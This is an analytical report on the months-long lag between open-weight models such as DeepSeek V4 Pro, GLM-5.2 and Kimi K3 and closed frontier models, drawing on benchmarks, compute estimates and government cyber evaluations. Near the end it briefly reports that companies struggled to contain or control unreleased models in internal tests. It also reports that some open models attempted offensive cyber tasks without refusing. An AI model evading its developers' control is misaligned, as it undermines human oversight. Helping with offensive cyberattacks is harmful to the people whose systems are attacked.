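The other likely explanation is that DeepSeek trained more heavily for public benchmarks. A developer can do this without cheating, for example by training its model on similar problems or by choosing the training method that raises a public score. Copies of the questions can also end up in the training data by accident. All of this helps less on a held-out benchmark.

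CAISI's suite includes two such tests. One is PortBench, which CAISI built itself. The model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases check the result. The other is a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps out of public view. They are called "semi-private" because a few outside companies may have seen some of them.

A comparison of 17 benchmarks, based mostly on data collected by Epoch AI, found the same pattern across open models in general. On eight private benchmarks, open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed ones. On nine public benchmarks, they were 4 to 6 months behind. The method was simple:

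1. The analysts marked off thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points.
2. They started a clock when the first closed model crossed a threshold.
3. They stopped it when the first open model did.
4. They threw out a threshold if an important model was missing from the data and would probably have changed the result.

This gave about 110 measurements. V4 Pro's estimates fit the pattern fairly well. The shorter estimates are based mostly on public tests, while CAISI's eight-month estimate depends heavily on private ones.

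The comparison can't prove that training for public tests causes the difference, because private benchmarks also tend to cover different skills. For example, all three reasoning benchmarks in the study were private. CAISI's results have the same problem. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Both that test and PortBench require a model to work through a long task with tools, so V4 Pro may just be weak at tasks of that kind.

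Some private tests may also favor closed models. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could in principle keep them. Evaluators can keep their questions from an open model's developer, and often do so by renting the model from another company, but these companies sometimes serve the model with faults that lower its scores. CAISI avoided that risk by running V4 Pro on cloud servers it managed itself.

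DeepSeek's internal tests are the best evidence that public scores overstate V4 Pro's capabilities. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that on these tests of agent work, V4 Pro did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, then about seven months old, and came close to Claude Opus 4.5, then about five months old. That is a longer lag than the public scores suggested, though DeepSeek had good reason to want a shorter one.

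In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) suggests a commercial reason for the pattern. Modern training depends on environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. The leading American companies pay enormous sums for new ones, and followers can often buy them later for much less. Chinese companies can therefore keep up on any skill whose benchmark resembles an existing environment. Newer work in fields such as law, accounting and health care is harder to copy because the data are more private.

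Lambert thinks the Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals because they benefit from appearing close behind. He also warns against dismissing their models as merely trained to score well on tests. He finds the models less robust in use than American ones, particularly on long tasks, but closer to them than many people expected.

### Effort, prompts and budgets

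A reasoning model's score also depends on how long it thinks. DeepSeek tested V4 Pro with reasoning switched off and at two levels of effort.

| Benchmark | Reasoning off | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 59.1% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% |

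DeepSeek V4 Pro scores one point lower on GPQA and 11 points lower on Apex at high effort than at maximum. The effort setting could easily change a lag estimate by months, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek and CAISI disagree, since both used maximum effort.

DeepSeek's and CAISI's setups did differ in other ways. For mathematics, DeepSeek prompted V4 Pro to prove its answers rigorously. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, DeepSeek used its own software and allowed up to 500 steps, while CAISI used a standard agent program with a fixed token budget. DeepSeek lists V4 Pro at 80.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% on that test, a gap of 0.2 points, whereas CAISI measured 74% and 79%, a gap of five points.

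Comparing models at equal token budgets also leaves out price. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and would have paid $0.28 for V4 Pro at DeepSeek's prices. A customer could therefore run V4 Pro about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. The extra attempts help only if the customer can reliably identify a successful one, which is often possible for software with good automatic tests.

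The Artificial Analysis index has a different weakness: its makers revise it. When V4 Pro came out, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) ranked it second among open models, behind Kimi K2.6. By June, when yaroslavvb collected the scores, V4 Pro was ahead of every earlier open model, including Kimi K2.6. The ranking probably flipped because Artificial Analysis had changed the index's tests.

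### Can CAISI's estimate be trusted?

Nobody outside CAISI can fully check its result. PortBench has to stay secret to be useful, so outsiders can't look for faulty tasks or for a scoring rule that happens to suit American models. CAISI has promised a detailed description of PortBench, but a description wouldn't let others rerun it. In a separate post on measurement science, CAISI complained that many AI evaluations don't state precisely what they measure.

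CAISI is also an American agency judging a Chinese competitor. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, which uses the center's new name, lists its official duties, including assessing "adversary" systems and working for American dominance of international standards. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

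CAISI has partial answers to both concerns. It committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. But its choice of subjects could still have favored American models. For example, CAISI gave ARC-AGI-2 a fifth of the total weight, which hurt V4 Pro a good deal.

CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA, measuring 90% where DeepSeek had reported 90.1%, so it evidently had the model running properly. But GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions, so the match is little evidence that CAISI's agent program got V4 Pro's best performance on PortBench or the hacking challenges.

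Several of CAISI's findings favored the Chinese companies, which makes deliberate bias less likely. It found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, though in 2025 it had reported that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones. AISI's results also give some support to a long lag. In a simulated attack on a company network, which takes a human expert about 20 hours, V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months old and had not been the best closed model at cyber tasks. AISI calls this weaker evidence than its 70 narrow tasks because it has few such simulations.

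Eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag on long or unfamiliar work, though DeepSeek's internal tests suggest it could be five to seven. The two-month estimates apply to well-known tests. A company whose work resembles those tests may find V4 Pro nearly as good as Claude Opus 4.6.

### CAISI's other assessments of Chinese models

CAISI has found similar strengths and weaknesses in other Chinese models. In September 2025, it reported that the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released that November, was the best Chinese model at the time. CAISI found that it scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test (93% to 92%) but far lower on the hacking benchmark Cybench (40% to 74%). CAISI did not say how many months behind either model was.

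In July 2026, CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on June 16. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. The estimates disagreed again. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind. Z.ai had rated the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Claude Opus 4.8.

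CAISI's figures put the lag at eight months in April and six in June, but its test suite changed between the two assessments. The July assessment dropped abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 17 points, and added ExploitBench, a browser-hacking test.

The two Chinese models' own scores are also hard to tell apart. The table includes CAISI's margins of error where it gives them.

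| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimated) | 39.3% ± 2.9 |
| PortBench | 43.8% ± 5.4 | 41.7% ± 4.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.6% ± 2.8 | 75.3% ± 2.0 |
| FrontierScience | 73.5% ± 3.1 | 74.5% ± 3.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90.4% ± 2.1 | 91.4% ± 2.0 |

GLM-5.2 clearly leads V4 Pro only in hacking, where V4 Pro's score is an estimate from a sample of the tasks. On PortBench, the only fully held-out capability test run on both models, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro.

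## Kimi K3: keeping pace with less compute

In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier." About a week later, on July 16, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, as The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* recounts. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released five weeks earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released one week earlier. Moonshot has roughly 300 employees and far less compute than either company, so K3 is a good case for examining how much keeping up depends on compute.

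### Where K3 stood at launch

Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. The table shows eight of the 35 benchmarks. The two knowledge-work tests use Elo ratings, as in chess, and the others are scored as percentages or out of 100.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
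|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon | Long programming tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| FrontierSWE | Hard programming tasks | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| BrowseComp | Finding information online | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Knowledge work | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 |
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work by agents | 1548 | 1583 | 1495 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
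| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

Moonshot chose these benchmarks, and 24 of the 35 test vision or agent work. None is a serious test of mathematics, as scaling01 points out. When Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Moonshot also ran K3 in its own coding software on most of the programming tests, though this made little difference on one of them, where K3 scored 67.5% with Moonshot's software and 67.3% with a neutral program. Moonshot concedes in its announcement that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience."

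In *Open models recap*, a podcast with Nathan Lambert, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect put K3 at about the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for his programming work. He liked its simple, readable code, but OpenAI's models then found unusual cases that K3 had missed.

Estimates of K3's lag again vary with the tests.

| Estimate by | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
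| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, when the weights came out | 95 days |
| Lambert | His judgment from several results | 3 to 5 months |
| scaling01 | Preliminary ECI score | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Trend lines through Chinese and American ECI scores | 6.1 months |

Raschka counts 95 days from April 23 to July 27, when Moonshot published the weights. Customers could already use K3 through Moonshot's service on July 16, which would make the lag 84 days.

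The Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agent work and short programming tasks, where K3 is strong, while the ECI covers more mathematics. scaling01 used the first results to calculate an unofficial ECI score of 155.5 for K3, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That places K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that the score is exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. K3 was a very good model, but on this evidence Chinese progress continued at the same rate.

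### How Moonshot built K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them on each token, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Its predecessor, K2, had 1 trillion and used 32 billion. Moonshot explains in the report, as described in genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, that open developers had quickly improved the later stages of training, but most were still applying them to models of about a trillion parameters. Moonshot thought that open models would converge as a result while the best closed models pulled further ahead, so it wanted a much larger model.

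A larger model takes more computation to train and run, and much of K3's design is meant to limit this. In standard attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. K3 uses standard attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it with each token.

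Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, explain the update. Each token produces a "key" and a "value," and looking up the key in the memory should return the value. The network corrects whatever the memory returned before:

new lookup = (1 − β) × old lookup + β × value

The network calculates β for each token. If β is 1, the new value replaces the old entry, and if β is 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way towards the new value. Old entries also fade, at rates the network sets separately for different parts of the memory. Because a fixed-size memory loses detail, Moonshot kept some layers of standard attention.

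Moonshot also changed how layers share information. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total, which dilutes the contributions of early layers. K3's Attention Residuals let a layer draw directly on the output of earlier groups of layers, giving each group its own weight. Chen and colleagues estimate that this improves compute efficiency by a factor of 1.25.

K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, where K2 used eight. It halves the width of the data before sending it, so reaching 16 experts takes no more communication than reaching eight did. To balance the load across experts, Moonshot improved on DeepSeek-V3's method, which raises or lowers each expert's bonus by a fixed step. K3's training software instead calculates the bonus directly from the latest router scores, which corrects an imbalance faster.

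Moonshot says these changes, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, this measures how much the model improves for a given amount of training compute.

For the later stages, Moonshot trained nine specialist models, one for each combination of three subjects (general tasks, agent work and coding) and three levels of effort. It then distilled them into one, much as DeepSeek had done for V4 Pro. During training and testing, it created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines where a model can safely run code. Near the end of development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimizing low-level chip code.

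### How much compute K3 took

*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, that took

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

With the same number of tokens, K3 would have taken about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 33 trillion tokens, the number DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, it would have taken 2.1 × 10²⁵. The table compares that range with figures for other models. The figures for GPT-4 and o1 are third-party estimates, and Epoch AI calls the one for o1 speculative.

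| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| o1 | December 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

On these assumptions, Moonshot used three to seven times as much compute for K3 as for K2. That increase is larger than the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, so scale contributed at least as much to K3 as better design did. K3 would also have used no more compute than GPT-4 did more than three years earlier.

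The training compute of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol isn't public. scaling01 estimates, based on a remark by the chief executive of the coding company Cursor, that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 have about 1.5 trillion parameters and GPT-5.6 has closer to 3 trillion. If that is right, K3 is as large as some of the models it was meant to match, and the leading labs must be spending their extra compute on something other than model size.

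AI companies use most of their compute for experiments and also need it to serve customers, so the gap between them is clearest in their total compute budgets. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. That comparison doesn't include Moonshot, but Lambert got a sense of its position when he visited. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he recalls shocking Moonshot researchers by joking that an average OpenAI researcher might have the equivalent of a few thousand Nvidia H100 chips.

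### What a tenfold gap predicts

Anson Ho of Epoch AI concluded in April that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier, because innovation and copying help both sides and distillation only narrows the gap. Moonshot, for example, published K3's design and much of the software, so Anthropic and OpenAI can now use whatever is better than their own.

It doesn't follow that companies with less compute should fall further and further behind. Suppose leader and follower both increase their "effective compute," meaning compute multiplied by efficiency, at the same rate. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

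lag = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, and Moonshot's training compute grew at least 3.3-fold between K2 and K3. Together they multiply effective compute by 33 a year, so a tenfold gap gives

ln(10) / ln(33) ≈ 0.66 years

or about eight months. If distillation lets the follower manage with a third of the compute, the lag falls to about four months. With a threefold annual improvement in efficiency instead of a tenfold one, the two results become 12 months and six.

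The inputs are rough, but the resulting lags are close to what analysts have measured, including Epoch's seven-month average for Chinese models. The lag should stay the same as long as the compute ratio does. To lengthen it, the leaders have to increase their compute advantage, but doubling the ratio from 10 to 20 adds only 2.4 months on the faster assumptions.

This partly explains a result that surprised Lambert. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he writes that he had expected the best closed models to pull further ahead because their developers have much more compute for training and research. Their lead didn't grow, especially from the second half of 2025 on. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute ratio hadn't changed much, although the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. An extra two months of lag would be hard to detect anyway, since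 the lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

### Why the lag may even have shrunk

After K3, Lambert thought the lag had fallen from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. If he is right, a steady compute ratio can't fully explain the lag. American officials point to distillation, but Lambert thinks it contributed at most a little to K3, and Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, doubts that distillation alone could explain K3's results.

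Lambert mainly suggests that Chinese companies turn money into capability more efficiently. Salaries are lower, and the researchers he and Brand met worked in teams of 200 or 300 people focused on a single model. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert that it also helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier. This fits Ho's view of copying better than it first appears to. A follower can skip experiments that the leader has already run, but only until it catches up.

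Chinese companies can also use a larger share of their compute for training because they have fewer customers. OpenAI has to serve ChatGPT's enormous number of users, and Anthropic has to serve a large base of businesses. This advantage shrinks as Chinese companies gain customers. Demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions.

Finally, scaling01 suspects that in July OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models than they had released. If so, K3 was further behind their best models than behind their best public ones.

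### Chips under export controls

US export controls restrict sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines needed to make them. The controls make training compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies but don't cut it off, because there are ways around them.

One way around the chip controls is smuggling. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through extensive networks. Another is renting chips in foreign data centers, for example in Malaysia. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says this is easy and makes part of the controls pointless. Lambert and Brand believe that both routes expanded a lot in the six to nine months before K3, so Moonshot probably had much more compute for K3 than for K2. They have no figures for this, and companies have good reason to hide it.

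Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million, but Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a chip's processor. China makes little of it, and Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch expects to run out during 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as China could supply, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

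Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on some jobs than on others. Epoch assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much computation per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model generates text, and generating attempts at problems takes up most of the computing in reinforcement learning. A Chinese company could therefore use Huawei chips for that work and keep its Nvidia chips for the rest. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its latest LongCat model entirely on Chinese chips, and Brand thinks it very likely that this is true.

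Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage* takes a more optimistic view of Chinese supply. It cites a 2,850% jump in chipmakers' first-half profits and a report that a state-backed company was starting to mass-produce lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Profits are weak evidence about compute, though, since a shortage can also increase them by raising prices. The lithography report would matter more if the machines can make advanced chips, which Epoch doesn't expect Chinese equipment to do until after 2030.

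### Amazon's Ergo

Compute is not the only thing that determines how closely a company follows the frontier. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, but its open-weight model Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, was 175 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, compared with 95 for Moonshot's K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. Ergo scored 323, level with Claude Fable 5 from June, while K3.1 Pro had scored 337 four weeks earlier.

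Ergo is a weaker test than it looks, because a company that owns many chips doesn't necessarily use them on one model. Raschka lists Ergo at about a trillion parameters, with 55 billion active per token, little more than half of K3's 104 billion. Amazon therefore used less compute than Moonshot unless it trained on many more tokens. Ergo also performed better than K3. The closed frontier had reached K3's level by April 23 but didn't reach Ergo's until Fable 5 came out in June. Ergo's lag is longer because it was released four months after K3.

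Google and Meta are better evidence that money and chips aren't enough. In July, Lambert ranked Moonshot third among all developers, ahead of SpaceX's AI division, Meta and Google. Timing partly explains Google's place, since he was judging it by a smaller Flash model. According to The Decoder, which cites Bloomberg, Google had delayed its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro for months because the model was missing its performance targets, especially in coding.

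These cases support a limited version of Ho's argument. The two companies ahead of Moonshot in July both had far more compute, and Moonshot got closer by training a much bigger model. But companies with plenty of chips differed in how well they used them, enough that several were behind a start-up with 300 people.

### Forecasts for 2027

Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and may well widen. American companies are building data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and slow domestic production hold back their Chinese rivals. He quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, who said the gap might be "actually widening." The leaders can also run more copies of their best models to speed up research, which could increase their lead even if the compute ratio stays constant. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to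 be about 17.5 times as powerful on paper as Huawei's, up from just under seven times in 2026.

Lambert also expects American closed models to pull ahead, but for economic reasons. In his mid-2026 forecast, he predicted that Chinese open-weight companies could have trouble raising money as soon as late 2026, and that this would affect their models three to nine months later. He also thinks closed developers will benefit from seeing how customers use their agents in real work. K3 made him less sure, and he wrote afterwards that it should raise most people's estimate of the chance that China takes the lead outright, though he still expected the best models to be American.

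scaling01's trend lines give both answers, depending on the scale. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027. On the ECI they never catch up, and they would reach 161 points, one more than Fable 5, around March 7, 2027, with a 90% range from late December to mid-June. scaling01 trusts the ECI more as a measure of general ability, because the other index leans heavily towards agent work and short programming tasks and takes no account of how difficult each benchmark is.

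Kimi K3.1 Pro has already passed Fable 5 on Raschka's scale, less than five months after Fable 5's release. This result doesn't refute the slower ECI forecast, because that scale also comes from Artificial Analysis, and K3 had looked closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's tests than on others. The American data centers could take longer to have a visible effect. Developers first have to train models in them, and by the formula above, even doubling the compute advantage would lengthen the lag by only two or three months.

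## Claude Mythos Preview: the lag behind a model that was held back

Kimi K3 came out five weeks after Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic had been holding back a similarly advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, for months. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, but didn't release it widely because it considered the model too good at exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected organizations, including Mozilla, Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business, so that they could fix their software first. The program, Project Glasswing, involved up to $100 million in free usage, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

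### When the clock starts

Most lag figures count from the day the public could first use the leading model. For Mythos Preview, the count could also start from either of two earlier dates. SemiAnalysis treats Fable 5, released on June 9, as the public version of Mythos and assumes that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, 114 days earlier. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own set of agent tests. If SemiAnalysis's assumption is right, K3's lag is 114 days longer when counted from the end of training than from Fable 5's release.

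| Clock starts at | Date in 2026 | Days until K3's launch (July 16) | Days until K3's weights (July 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed end of training | February 15 | 151 | 162 |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview | April 7 | 100 | 111 |
| Public release of Fable 5 | June 9 | 37 | 48 |

These figures flatter K3, which had not caught up with Fable 5 on broader measures. SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work. On the other hand, the first two rows ignore the time Moonshot had K3 before launching it. To compare what the two companies could do privately, both delays have to go into the calculation:

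lag between developers = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If Moonshot had K3 ready 30 days before launch, the lag between the developers was 37 + 114 − 30 = 121 days, or about four months. The 30 days are a guess, but followers do sometimes wait to release a finished model. For example, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work, as Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

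The February date is the least certain of the three. SemiAnalysis assumed it for the sake of argument, and a model can improve a lot after its developer has a working version. Epoch AI found test results for two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version was about as good at cyber tasks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better. So Anthropic may have had the full capability for seven weeks before the announcement, or for much less time.

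OpenAI kept GPT-4 private for longer, releasing it 218 days after it finished training. Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 16 months after GPT-4's release, or more than 23 months after GPT-4 finished training. The lag between the ends of the two models' training is shorter than that by however long Meta spent preparing its release.

SemiAnalysis uses this comparison to answer the objection that followers only look closer now because Anthropic and OpenAI spend longer on safety testing. If the leader's delay fell from 218 days to 114, longer testing can't explain the narrower gap, and the followers' progress since GPT-4 is real. But the comparison covers only two models, one of which has an assumed date. The 114 days also end with Fable 5, which has safeguards against advanced cyberattack requests, so ordinary customers still couldn't use all of the skills that had worried Anthropic.

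Holding the model back probably delayed distillation more than rivals' other methods of catching up. Rivals knew from April 7 that such a jump was possible, and the same kind of hint had helped DeepSeek after o1. But they couldn't openly buy the new model's answers until June, so they had to wait about two months longer to distill it.

### How big the jump was

The best evidence on Mythos Preview is for cyber capability. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a special version of its capabilities index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this trend (90% interval: three to 13 months), which would have reached its score in about November 2026. GPT-5.5, also from April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

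Some observers had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI thinks these observers were misled partly by results from the early version of Mythos Preview and partly by benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum. The models' scores differed more clearly on newer, harder tests.

Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, and Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in finding them. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

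Mythos Preview also showed signs of a broader advance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found the model could work for "at least" 16 hours. That was near the limit of what METR could measure with its existing tasks.

A model seven months ahead of trend is more than seven months ahead of a follower that trails the trend. If a follower usually stays four to seven months behind the old trend line, it would need 11 to 14 months from April 2026 to reach Mythos Preview's level, and would arrive between March and June 2027. With Epoch's full interval, the range widens to November 2026 through December 2027. A follower that copied whatever caused the jump could get there sooner.

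### Open-weight models in cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute published its first comparison of open and closed models' cyber skills in July 2026. It put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch published its own estimate in October.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
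|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Internal evaluations | Not stated | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | Not stated | 6 to 7 months |

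The narrowing is probably real, since AISI measured both periods itself and thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models. But all the closed models named in the table are older than Mythos Preview. The lags are measured by looking back to earlier closed models, so a sudden jump by the leader doesn't change them at first. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

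In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested Kimi K3 against newer American models, which had their safeguards off. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes them as "the most cyber-capable" American models. The main benchmark, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives credit for partial progress.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
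|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe outcome | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in a 32-step simulated attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, from a month earlier, but fell well short of the American models. It finished the simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models in earlier testing finished it six and seven times. The institutes call the results preliminary. They could run only a few tests on K3, and they based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone.

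Z.ai then presented GLM-5.3 as a rival to the top American models in cybersecurity. On October 16, Epoch AI ranked it as the best open-weight model on its cyber index but placed it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. GLM-5.3 was already in use by August 21, when SemiAnalysis wrote about it. Six to seven months before that date is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

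On this evidence, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview in cyber capability by mid-October. The lag was therefore at least six months from the announcement and perhaps eight from the end of training. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Epoch's comparison and might have changed the result. The lag in general capability may also be different, because K3.1 Pro has passed Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis scale.

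The lag matters in cybersecurity because it gives defenders time to fix their software. Once an open model reaches the same level, its developer can no longer choose who uses it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the government tests.

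### Models that stay inside the companies

Anthropic did tell the public about Mythos Preview. By November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that the companies had struggled to contain or control these models in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use or even stop training new ones.

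There is public evidence that the companies have better models than the ones they sell, though anonymous employees' opinions can't show how many months ahead those models are, and Mills gives no scores. Anthropic has used an internal research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. Some of the advantage could come from how the companies run their models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than outsiders do.

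OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us," but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If either company holds back a future model for longer than Anthropic held back Mythos, the public lag will understate that company's lead by more than it did with Mythos.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

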